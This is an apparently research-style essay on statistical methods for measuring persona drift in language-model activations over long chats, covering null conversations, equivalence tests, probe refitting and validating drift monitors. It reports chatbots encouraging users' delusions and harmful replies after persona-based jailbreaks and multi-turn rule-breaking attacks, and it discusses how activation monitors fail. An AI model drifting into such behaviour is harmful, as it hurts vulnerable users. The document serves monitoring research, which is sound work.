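The most important precaution is to use at least two different kinds of filler, such as varied prose and lorem ipsum. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) applies this logic to a score for how much a reply contributes, padding replies with irrelevant text, repeats of the reply's own points, or new relevant points. Only the new points raised the score much, whereas a score that merely tracked length would have risen by similar amounts in all three cases.

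In a drift study, the spread between fillers roughly measures how much their content matters. Baherwani and colleagues tested fillers on multiplication problems with Qwen3-235B. At one filler length, when the prompt had ten worked examples, all 17 fillers raised accuracy, by a mean of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5 between fillers. Without examples, accuracy fell by a mean of 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.9, though four fillers still raised it. An effect common to all added text could explain most of the first result but not the second. If changes in p vary as much between fillers as accuracy did without examples, no single filler can serve as the length baseline.

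An empty-context arm, with nothing before the probe, is also necessary to measure the effect of the filler itself. Ding and colleagues score drift relative to each model's own filler arm, which sets that arm to zero and hides this effect. Any sentence that introduces the filler, such as "Here is some background text", needs its own arm too. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that, in models that process images and text, such a phrase after the question changed the distribution of answer margins (how strongly a model favours one answer over another) even without filler.

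Testing several lengths, such as 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, separates the effect of having any filler from the effect of its amount. If p falls by 1 with the first 500 tokens and by only another 0.1 up to 32,000, the model is mainly reacting to the presence of filler. A steady decline fits a length effect better. Results from short contexts may not hold in longer ones, since padding with spaces suddenly became harmful between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

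The last check is to project the same activations onto directions unrelated to persona. These projections should barely change if the effect is specific to the Assistant Axis. If filler moves an activation by a vector of length L, the projection of that movement onto a random direction in D dimensions has a standard deviation of L/√D, which is about 1.4 for L = 100 and D = 5,000. A change of −2 along the Assistant Axis would then be unremarkable, while a change of −10 would be about seven standard deviations from zero.

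Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so comparing against random directions can make an ordinary change look unusual. A better comparison includes directions along which ordinary chats vary about as much as they do along the Assistant Axis. These directions also have to be nearly perpendicular to the axis, because a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to it would move by −0.6 if the activation shifted by −2 purely along the axis.

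The main direction along which Lu and colleagues' role vectors vary is too similar to the Assistant Axis to serve as an unrelated direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) accounts for this overlap by counting only the part of a shift that exceeds what a random direction with the same cosine would produce.

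## Estimating the drift that remains

Once a researcher has measured p in the target and in a null conversation, the simplest estimate of what remains is the difference between two changes:

residual drift = (target end − target start) − (null end − null start).

Subtracting the starting values removes any constant offset between the chats. If the topic of one chat raises p by 3 throughout, the 3 appears in both the starting and ending values and cancels. Subtracting also adds noise, because the result depends on four measurements instead of two. With a fixed probe question, every arm can start from the same empty context, so the starting values cancel and only the two end values are needed.

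### One target, three residuals

In this invented example, a researcher replays a target chat and three kinds of baseline chat, all 10,000 tokens long, and measures p in each one, using the same probe question and supplied answer.

| Arm | Start | End | Change | Residual drift of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40 | 22 | −18 | |
| Benign chats (average) | 40 | 35 | −5 | −13 |
| Filler (average) | 40 | 33 | −7 | −11 |
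| Shuffled transcripts (average) | 40 | 24 | −16 | −2 |

The target chat lowered p by 13 units more than ordinary chats of the same length did, and by 11 units more than filler text of the same length did. Only 2 of the 18 units of drift depend on the original message order.

The three residuals add up to −26, which is more than the target's whole observed fall of −18, because the sum counts that fall three times. Their average, −8.7, doesn't correspond to a comparison with any of the nulls.

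The residuals −11 and −2 add up to −13 by coincidence, so the sum is not evidence that the benign residual consists of a filler part and an order part. If the filler had ended at 30, its residual would be −8 and the sum would no longer match, while the other two residuals would stay the same.

The benign residual always equals the sum of two differences. Here, the target fell 2 further than the shuffled transcripts, and the shuffled transcripts fell 11 further than the benign chats. The second difference doesn't depend on the filler baseline. It combines the effect of content that works in any order with any effect of the incoherence caused by shuffling.

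### Summarising the whole curve

Comparing only the start and end of a chat misses a drop of 15 followed by a recovery. It also misses drift before the first measurement, which is a risk because the answers Ding and colleagues scored had already changed by their first checkpoint.

To find the difference in slopes, the researcher fits a straight line to each curve and subtracts the null's slope from the target's. This uses every measurement, so one odd reply matters less. If the curves in the example were straight, the slopes would be −1.8 per 1,000 tokens for the target and −0.5 for the benign chats, a difference of −1.3.

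Slopes mislead when curves level off, because the fitted slope depends on how long the chat runs. Suppose p falls from 40 to 22 over the first 3,000 tokens and then stays there, with a measurement every 1,000 tokens. The total fall is 18 however long the chat continues, but the fitted slope per 1,000 tokens is −6.0 if the chat stops at 3,000 tokens, −1.4 if it runs to 10,000 and −0.4 if it runs to 20,000.

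Drift may often level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models with GPT-4.1. It measured outputs, not activations, using the KL divergence between each open model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level specific to each model instead of growing steadily.

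Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force that pulls the divergence D back when it strays. As evidence, they fit

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t),

and interpret a negative b as the force and −a/b as the level at which D settles. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 and the level was 14.8.

A negative b is weak evidence for such a force. Independent draws around a constant also produce one, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. In that case the expected b is −1 and the fit explains half the variance in the changes, close to the 49% it explained for Llama 3.1 70B. In series this short, even a random walk, which has no stable level, tends to give a negative b. When Dongre and colleagues reminded Llama 3.1 8B of its goal, b was −2.44, which contradicts the theory because it would make each deviation 44% larger than the last and opposite in sign.

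The plateaus are visible in the drift curves without this regression. When a curve plateaus, the average of its last few measurements minus its starting value summarizes the drift better than the slope does.

The most informative option is to plot the difference at each matched token count t:

residual drift at t = [target(t) − target start] − [null(t) − null start].

Measuring the gap at several token counts shows when it opens and whether it closes again. Reporting only the largest gap is misleading. With 15 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Measurements from one chat are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. To avoid this, the researcher can choose one token count in advance, or compare the target chat's largest gap with the largest gap from each benign chat.

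Two chats matched only on token count can also differ in their number of turns. At 6,000 tokens, one chat may be in its tenth exchange and the other in its sixth.

### Why turns are not independent samples

Each reply in a chat depends on what came before it, so 15 replies from one chat give less information about drift than 15 independent measurements would. Suppose that the random variation in each reply has a correlation of 0.8 with that in the previous reply, 0.64 with that in the reply before it, and so on. The average of 15 replies is only about as precise as the average of 2.3 independent ones. An ordinary regression of p on turn number assumes independent errors, so its standard error is much too small.

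The problem is worse when a researcher compares two series that both change slowly, such as p and a rating of the user's distress. Such series often correlate even when they are unrelated, which statisticians call a nonsense correlation. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical example that linked neurons in mice to cryptocurrency prices.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable. A standard significance test found a relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations. Harris also fitted a model on some stretches of trials and tested it on others, but the unrelated data still looked predictable in 54% of simulations with one kind of behavioural variable and 92% with another. Removing the slow trends with a simple model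 before testing also left too many false positives.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows how much this can matter for a scientific claim. Earlier studies had reported that many neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region, track the expected reward of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a standard analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks. The analysis classified 42% of them as tracking expected reward, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't reduce the error.

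They then required each neuron to match the rewards in its own session better than those in other sessions. In recordings from rats, the share of neurons that passed fell from 32% to 3.6%. Other researchers still defend the original claim, but even *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* accepts that a genuine correlation is hard to demonstrate when both signals fluctuate slowly.

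Researchers would make the same mistake in a drift study if they treated a correlation between p and distress across the turns of one chat as evidence that the two are linked. Anything else that rises steadily through the chat, including the token count, could correlate with p just as well.

### Whole conversations as data points

Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, so each complete history is one data point. In a drift study, that history is a whole conversation. A suitable analysis has four steps.

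1. Reduce each chat to one number, such as its change in p from start to end.
2. For each target, subtract the average change of its matched null chats. This gives one residual per target. Subtracting 19 benign chats one at a time would give 19 residuals that all share the target's noise.
3. Average the residuals over all targets.
4. Bootstrap the result. Draw targets at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study, keeping each one together with its nulls, and recompute the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms a confidence interval.

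Pairing reduces noise if a target and its null tend to change together, for example because they share a simulated user. Suppose each target has one null and the changes in each arm have a standard deviation of 8. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 11.3 if the changes are uncorrelated, but only 8 if their correlation is 0.5. That correlation halves the number of pairs needed for the same precision.

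The unit being resampled sometimes has to be larger than a conversation. Ding and colleagues resample whole coding sessions, but sessions from the same person may also be alike. Hafez and colleagues analysed 58 chats with AI assistants, all from one author, so they treat their results as purely descriptive. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 100 chats in each domain came from only five user personas. To support a claim about users in general, a researcher would have to resample people or personas, each with all of their chats. Five personas are too few to bootstrap, because the bootstrap interval for an average of five values is only about 63% as wide as a standard t interval.

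Other conversations can also serve as substitute series. To test whether p follows the user's distress, the researcher measures how well the two curves match within each chat, then pairs each p curve with the distress curve from another chat. If the mismatched pairs match equally well, the original match may only reflect a shape that most chats share. Harris's version of this method, called session permutation, produced false positives at the expected rate in the simulations. The method can't rule out a third factor that differs between chats. For example, some users may write longer messages, which express more distress and also lower p.

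Randomisation gives a stronger test when the researcher controls the user's messages. The researcher randomly selects the turns at which the user makes emotional disclosures, then draws 999 alternative schedules in the same way and checks whether p follows the real schedule more closely than it follows the alternatives. Harris calls these alternatives pseudosessions. Of the methods in Harris's comparison, only this one can show that one series affects the other.

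### Showing that no meaningful drift remains

A small residual whose confidence interval includes zero does not show that the target and the null are the same, because the interval may also include large effects. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that about half of scientific papers misreport non-significant results as showing no effect.

An equivalence test can support a claim that any difference is negligible. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets a margin m, the smallest residual that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a standard procedure with two one-sided tests, one for whether the residual is above −m and one for whether it is below +m. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the residual lies entirely between −m and +m.

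Suppose that the average residual against shuffled transcripts is −2, the residuals have a standard deviation of 8, and the margin is 4.

| Pairs | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5.3 to 1.3 | −4.7 to 0.7 | undetermined |
| 100 | −3.6 to −0.4 | −3.3 to −0.7 | order has an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |

With 25 pairs, the data are compatible both with no effect of order and with an effect larger than the margin, so the researcher can conclude only that the study was too small to tell. With 100 pairs, the residual differs from zero but is too small to matter by the standard the researcher set.

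Lakens also gives an approximate formula for the sample size. For paired data, an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true residual is zero, it becomes

number of pairs ≈ 8.56 × (standard deviation / m)².

With a standard deviation of 8 and a margin of 4, this gives 35 pairs. Halving the margin to 2 raises the number to about 137. If the true residual is −2, 35 pairs have about a 40% chance of showing that it lies within a margin of 4. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 100 pairs.

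The margin is the hardest part to justify. When theory offers no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to examine. In a drift study, this would let researchers with smaller samples set wider margins and treat more drift as negligible. With 25 pairs, the margin would be about 4.7.

A margin based on behaviour is better. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between p on a model's first reply and its rate of harmful replies on the next turn. A researcher could estimate how far p has to fall before harmful replies become noticeably more common and set the margin below that. Whatever its basis, the researcher has to fix the margin in advance, as Ding and colleagues did when they used ±0.08 points for one comparison of behavioural scores.

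### Scaling by the spread of benign chats

A residual of −13 may be large in one model and ordinary in another. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the change across benign chats makes it comparable across models. The target is 3.25 standard deviations below the benign average if that standard deviation is 4, but 1.3 below if it is 10.

The divisor has to be the spread between chats, not the standard error of their average, because the standard error shrinks as the researcher adds chats. With 100 benign chats and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 0.4, and the same target would score −32.5. That score mostly reflects how precisely the researcher knows the benign average rather than how unusual the target is.

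The spread is uncertain in small samples, with a standard error of about 17% for 19 chats. It also depends on how strictly the researcher screened the chats. A narrow set of calm programming chats will vary little, so almost any other conversation will look extreme by comparison.

### Choosing the layer and direction in advance

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and reporting only the one with the largest residual is likely to exaggerate the drift. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which would reduce the inflation but not eliminate it.

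There is more than one reasonable choice of layer. Lu and colleagues measured drift at the middle layer, but layers 56 to 71 of this model worked best when they intervened to stop p from falling below a set floor. The choice of direction also matters. The Assistant Axis and the main direction among role vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, but they could still give somewhat different residuals for the same chats.

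It is safest to fix the layer and direction before computing any residuals. Researchers who want to search for them can use half of the conversations and test the best choice on the other half. They can also repeat the search for every null chat and compare the target's best layer with each null's best layer.

### Random directions as a further check

Even with the axis fixed in advance, a residual may be part of a much larger movement that is mostly unrelated to the assistant persona. To check, the researcher applies the residual-drift formula to whole activation vectors. This gives a residual vector whose projection onto the Assistant Axis is the residual drift.

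If the residual vector has a length of 60 and the residual drift is −13, the cosine between the vector and the axis is −0.22. Random directions in 5,000 dimensions are a poor comparison for real activations and, as with filler, would make this cosine look extraordinary. In Lu and colleagues' models, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors. If the residual vector and the axis both lay within the same 50 dimensions, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and −0.22 would be unremarkable.

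A fairer comparison reuses the replies the researcher built the axis from. The researcher can label them "default" or "role-play" at random, then subtract the averages as before. The resulting direction has no intended meaning but still reflects how real replies vary. The researcher can make 999 such directions, scale each to length one and compute the residual along it. If the residual along the true axis is larger than nearly all of these, general movement is a poor explanation for the result.

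### Ranking a single transcript

Some claims about drift rest on one transcript, often one that became famous because the model behaved strangely. There are no other targets to average or resample, but the researcher can rank the transcript against M null chats:

P = (1 + number of nulls that fall at least as far) / (M + 1).

P is a one-sided p-value, written with a capital letter to distinguish it from the projection p. The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. With 99 nulls, the smallest possible P is 0.01, and if three of them fall at least as far as the target, P is 0.04. A P of 0.001 requires at least 999 nulls.

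These values are valid only if the nulls are exchangeable with the target, meaning that an ordinary target would be as likely as any null to rank lowest. Chats of a different length or from a different model don't meet this condition. A set of 99 variations on five scripts also fails to meet it, because the variations may resemble one another far more than they resemble the target.

Choosing a transcript because it is famous also breaks exchangeability. Suppose people share the strangest of a million chats, and strange behaviour correlates with a low projection. That chat would almost certainly rank lowest against 99 others even if all the chats had the same underlying causes and differed only by chance. A P of 0.01 would confirm that the transcript is unusual, which is why it was chosen, but not that its content caused the drift.

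A fresh run, in which the same model writes new replies to the same user messages, is more informative. The researcher ranks the new chat against the nulls. A low rank is better evidence that the messages themselves matter, because nobody selected the new replies for being strange. Ten fresh runs give a steadier estimate for those messages, but they still represent only one user.

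## What residual drift can and cannot establish

A researcher can replay the target and all three nulls, measure p on the same probe question after each, and see which of these arms moved. For each of four possible patterns, the table gives the strongest reading and a rival explanation. Two arms "move alike" only if an equivalence test shows that any difference between them is negligible.

| Pattern | Strongest reading | Rival explanation | Further test |
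|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target moves | The content moves p, but only in its original order | The messages with the most effect came last, or shuffling made the chat incoherent | Keep the last few exchanges in place and shuffle the rest in large blocks |
| Target and filler move alike | The amount of text explains the drift | The filler moves p for a reason of its own, by about as much as the target's content does | Use a second kind of filler and compare with the benign chats |
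| Target and shuffled transcripts move alike, benign chats stay still | The content moves p in any order | The style of the chat or the user's persistence moves p, whatever the subject | Run benign chats with the same style or the same persistence |
| All arms move | Long contexts in general move p | The probe question reacts to any preceding text, or each null moves p for a different reason | Use several lengths, several probe questions and unrelated directions |

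If the target and filler chats move alike, the benign chats are the best guide to why. They are as long as the filler, so if they don't move, length alone is a poor explanation and the match is probably a coincidence. However, if a benign chat is full of how-to questions, those questions may offset a drop in p caused by length. A different kind of benign chat, such as small talk, would reveal this.

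Style is a serious alternative explanation for drift that shuffling doesn't change, because shuffled transcripts keep the style of the original. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the dimensions of activation space that distinguish personas with those that distinguish styles, such as formal and casual writing. The overlap between persona and style was 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.097 for persona and topic and about 0.002 for random dimensions. Most of what distinguishes personas therefore lies outside the style dimensions, but a large change in style could still shift activations along a persona direction.

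The specific history may also matter less than the kind of material it contains. Ding and colleagues found that an unrelated coding session changed the style of models' answers about as much as the original session did, so they don't attribute the change to any single session's history.

Even when all arms move, some can move more than others. In the earlier four-arm example, every arm fell, but the target fell 13 units more than the benign chats.

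A null condition that shows no change is informative only if the measure can detect change. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how stored facts about a user alter a model's reasoning, therefore includes a positive control, a condition known to produce large drift. For the Assistant Axis, the positive control could be a system prompt telling the model to play a ghost. If p doesn't fall under that prompt, a flat curve in other conditions isn't evidence that the model didn't drift.

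### A control inside the same context

Lampinen and colleagues controlled for length without a second conversation, by testing Gemma 3 27B on both on-topic and generic questions after the same replayed chat. For each set of questions, they measured how well their factuality direction separated the answers by computing

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer).

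The margin is positive when the direction sorts the answers correctly and negative when it sorts them in reverse. It turned negative only for questions on the chat's own topic. Those topics were the model's consciousness and chakras (the energy centres of some spiritual traditions), the latter in a chat where the model came to describe itself as a god.

The margin comes from activations. The model's accuracy when it answered the questions, which is a behavioural measure, changed in a similar way.

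| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness chat | After the chakras chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The generic questions came just as late in the context, so a pure length effect should have lowered accuracy on them too. Even if the questions about consciousness were harder to begin with and length lowers accuracy more on hard questions, confusion alone should bring accuracy on yes/no questions toward 50%, not below it. Always answering "yes" would not bring it below 50% either, because half of the correct answers were "no".

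The consciousness result only weakly supports this argument. The percentages fit 19 and then 8 correct answers out of 22, and guessing gives 8 or fewer about 14% of the time. The chakras result is much stronger. Its percentages imply at least nine questions, and guessing would get nine in a row wrong once in 512 tries.

Other comparisons count against length as the explanation. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model's turns alternated between the two sides. When they extended the chakras chat by one exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved partway back. A steady effect of length can't explain either reversal, because the context only gets longer.

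Lu and colleagues saw something similar on the Assistant Axis. When a user told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of insider information, p began low. It rose as the user asked for practical explanations, and the model then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

In the consciousness chat, factual and non-factual answers also both moved somewhat towards the non-factual end. Length could have caused this common shift, which the margin does not show. A drift curve for the Assistant Axis would show such a shift, because it plots the level of p. A drift study can reuse the design with two probe questions, one related to the chat's topic and one not. If p falls only on the related question, length is a poor explanation.

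### Stories and roles

The margin also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness chat live, so the reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the replies. They also tried two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under study. Both stories moved the margin much less than the chats did, although the second moved it more than the first. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts more when the context gives it a role than when the context contains openly fictional material.

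The stories are not a length-matched control. Each consists of one request and one story, while the chats run over several turns, and Lampinen and colleagues don't report matching the token counts. They asked for one story to be ten pages long, so it may have been longer than the chats. If it was, its weak effect is further evidence against length as the explanation. If the stories were shorter, length or the number of turns could explain part of the difference. A fairer test would split a story into as many exchanges as the chat, with the same number of tokens in each.

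Playing a role also isn't enough to reverse a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. With a system prompt, the model identified as the character every time. But falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, scored only slightly closer to true than other falsehoods on the same topics. They also induced characters with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, and equally long lists of neutral facts didn't reproduce the effect.

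The two studies used different models and fitted their directions differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The results may differ because the model in the replayed chats had apparently asserted the disputed claims itself, turn after turn. One test would be to replay a chat in which the user makes the same claims and the model only acknowledges them.

### When the direction changes its meaning

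A direction may show real residual drift but no longer measure what it is named for, and no null conversation can solve this problem.

In a hypothetical model with two-dimensional activations, default replies in short exchanges average (10, 0) and role-playing replies average (0, 0), so the axis is (1, 0). After a long therapy chat, default replies average (4, 8) and role-playing replies average (4, −2). The two kinds of reply are still 10 units apart, but they now differ along (0, 1). On the original axis, p for default replies has fallen from 10 to 4. If benign chats leave p at 10, the residual drift is −6, although the model is still in its default character. Adding more null conversations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the researcher would measure them all along the same outdated axis.

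Lampinen and colleagues had a version of this problem when they first fitted the factuality direction in empty contexts only. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers, the margin reversed for plain science questions. The direction had apparently been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the data for fitting the direction, but the margin still reversed for on-topic questions after the chats. It could have reversed because the model now represented the claims as true, or because the direction still partly tracked what the character should say. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief as the explanation.

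*Not One Belief* (2026) found similar behavior in a probe fitted at the first turn and then left unchanged. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

The generic questions offer some protection, because they show that the direction still separated true from false answers on other subjects in the same context. A drift study can check the Assistant Axis in the same way. At the end of the long chat, the researcher adds either a neutral question or a request to play one of the original roles, and measures p on the reply. If p differs between the two kinds of reply by as much as it did in short exchanges, the axis still works in that context. In the two-dimensional example, this difference would have shrunk from 10 to 0.

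### Refitting, behaviour and interventions

If the check fails, the researcher can refit the direction on replies from long chats, which often recovers information that the old direction misses. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct often failed on new kinds of data, but that probes fitted separately to each kind still worked. The labels for refitting have to come from a judge that reads the replies without seeing p, because otherwise the old direction would define the new one.

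The original and refitted directions can give different results. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on descriptions of each character's worldview, then scored modern facts that the character's era would have rejected. The facts moved towards false on a direction refitted to the trained model, but not on the original direction. A behavioural test supported the refitted direction, since the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A chat doesn't change a model's weights as fine-tuning does, so the two directions may diverge less in a drift study.

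Researchers also need to measure behaviour, because the same projection can accompany very different conduct. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon lay about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A low p therefore doesn't identify which character has replaced the assistant, or whether it is dangerous. To find out, a researcher can challenge the model's claims and see whether it stands by them. Sturgeon and colleagues did this with a fixed question, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and found that the model's truth scores agreed only loosely with its behaviour. It defended about 7% of false claims whose truth score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

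Interventions test whether p affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues prevented p from falling below a floor τ by replacing each activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

A floor of 10 adds 6 units along v when the projection is 4 and changes nothing when the projection is already above 10. Using the floor at several layers cut two models' harmful replies to persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from several chats that had gone wrong, the models with the floor gave more measured replies.

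This is good evidence that activity along the axis influences behaviour. It doesn't show what lowered p, because keeping p above a floor would work equally well whether content, order or length caused the fall. A push of the same size along an unrelated direction would show whether the effect is specific to this axis.

Interventions also have problems in long contexts. Pushing activations along another direction fitted by Lampinen and colleagues made the model more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context, but less likely after the chakras chat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the information a probe reads remains in the activations after its direction is deleted, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the information was unimportant. A new probe fitted after the deletion can show what is still readable.

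### Replaying published breakdowns

Much of the public interest in drift comes from chats in which a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions. The largest collection, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), has 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of these chats were with GPT-4o. Outside researchers can't read its activations, so they can only replay the text in an open model and measure p there.

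That measurement shows how the open model responds to the text. The original model may have responded differently, since models vary widely in how they behave in the same chat. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the same 30 user messages, simulating a developing psychosis, led to four kinds of trajectory across fifteen models. In the DelusionEval replays of Moore and colleagues, the share of replies with delusional behaviour ranged from 11.2% to 70.0% across models. Both studies scored replies, so they don't show how much activations differ. The three open models of Lu and colleagues drifted in broadly similar ways, though, which gives some hope that a result in one model carries over to others.

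A transcript may also omit part of what the original model read. A hidden system prompt or a memory feature that inserts notes from earlier chats can move p before the user types anything. Moore, Anthis and colleagues note that logs often don't contain a person's whole history with the chatbot, and they couldn't identify which model nine of the participants used. A researcher can replay the transcript with several plausible system prompts and invented memory notes. If the residual hardly changes, the missing text may not matter much, but the original value of p remains unknown.

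Selection bias is harder to fix. Many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the collection excludes logs without signs of delusion, so it has no ordinary chats for comparison. Length is also correlated with content in these logs. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. If such messages prolong chats, a benign chat of hundreds of messages is unusual and may not represent ordinary use.

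If a transcript lowers p in an open model more than suitable null conversations do, then something about the text other than its length lowers p in that model. Replaying the transcript can't establish that the same drop happened inside the original chatbot, or that it caused the breakdown.

The claim that the open model's persona changed needs support from a refitted direction and from behaviour. The transcript may show the original model replying out of character, but the replay adds no direct evidence about that model's internal state.

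Residual drift can't establish that a chat harmed the user, because p doesn't measure anything about the user. Lu and colleagues found a correlation between p and harmful replies, but it comes from test questions, and p accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful replies. Moore, Anthis and colleagues had no data on clinical outcomes and describe their findings as correlations. Looking only at breakdowns also can't show that p predicts them, because we'd need to know how often p falls as far in chats that end well.

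### When a monitor only has to predict

Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a live signal that a model is leaving its intended character. Someone running such a monitor could dismiss most of the objections above, because the monitor just has to flag bad chats early enough for someone to act. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether length, style or distress lowers p, or whether "assistant" is the right name for the axis.

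A monitor can keep working after a model's representations change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests can be reused on a model's successors, although the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts has rotated. But whether a monitor predicts well needs its own evidence, because confounds can make a useless monitor look excellent.

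*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), for example, simulated 7,525 attempts to talk models into breaking their rules over several turns, and used encodings of the text, not activations, to predict which would succeed. Its classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, which means that a random successful attack scored higher than a random failed one 99.1% of the time. However, successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the total distance between successive encodings also grows with every turn. Cutting every chat to six turns lowered the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.70.

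Length would be a legitimate predictor if the monitor had it before the attack ended, but the final number of turns was available only once the attack had succeeded or failed. The weaker signal that remained after controlling for length is more useful because it predicted the outcome better than chance after as few as two turns.

Rare events make the task harder still. The share of alarms that are genuine is

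r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)),

where r is the share of bad chats that the monitor catches, b is the share of all chats that are bad, and f is the false-alarm rate. With chats of equal length, Ozmen and Majumdar's best classifier caught 68% of successful attacks, and 32% of its alarms were genuine. Since 22% of the attacks succeeded, f was about 40%. If only one chat in 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 600 would be genuine. To make half of the alarms genuine, f would have to be below 0.07%. Even a test with no false alarms at all would need more than 4,000 ordinary chats to show that with 95% confidence.

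In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) claim to have a real-time warning signal, but their validation falls well short of this. Their formula projects a model's average activation onto the difference between undesirable and desirable answers. It correctly predicted whether an undesirable answer would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases (three questions put to each of seven small models). For long chats, they used the logs of the 19 harmed users. The share of earlier content that was undesirable best predicted the next reply, while conversation length had almost no effect. This result is useful for those users, but it does not measure false alarms among everyone else.

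A convincing validation of p as a warning signal would meet these conditions:

- The test chats come from ordinary use, whatever their outcome, and include many long, uneventful ones.
- The researcher fixes the direction, layer and alarm threshold on one set of users and tests them on another.
- A judge who can't see p decides which chats went wrong and at which turn.
- The monitor reads only the text before that turn.
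- It does better than simple alternatives, such as the token count or a classifier that reads the user's messages.
- The researcher reports false alarms separately for short and long chats, because the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues had very different error rates on long prompts.
- The operator repeats the test whenever the model or its system prompt changes.

Benign length-matched chats are also useful here for finding false alarms, rather than as a baseline to subtract. If p falls in every long chat, the alarm will keep going off for people who are only debugging code.

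The defence justifies the alarm but not any particular response to it. An operator who raises p after an alarm assumes that a low p causes bad replies, and one who ends long chats assumes that length causes them. Each response needs its own test, ideally by applying it to a random half of the flagged chats and comparing what happens next in the two halves.
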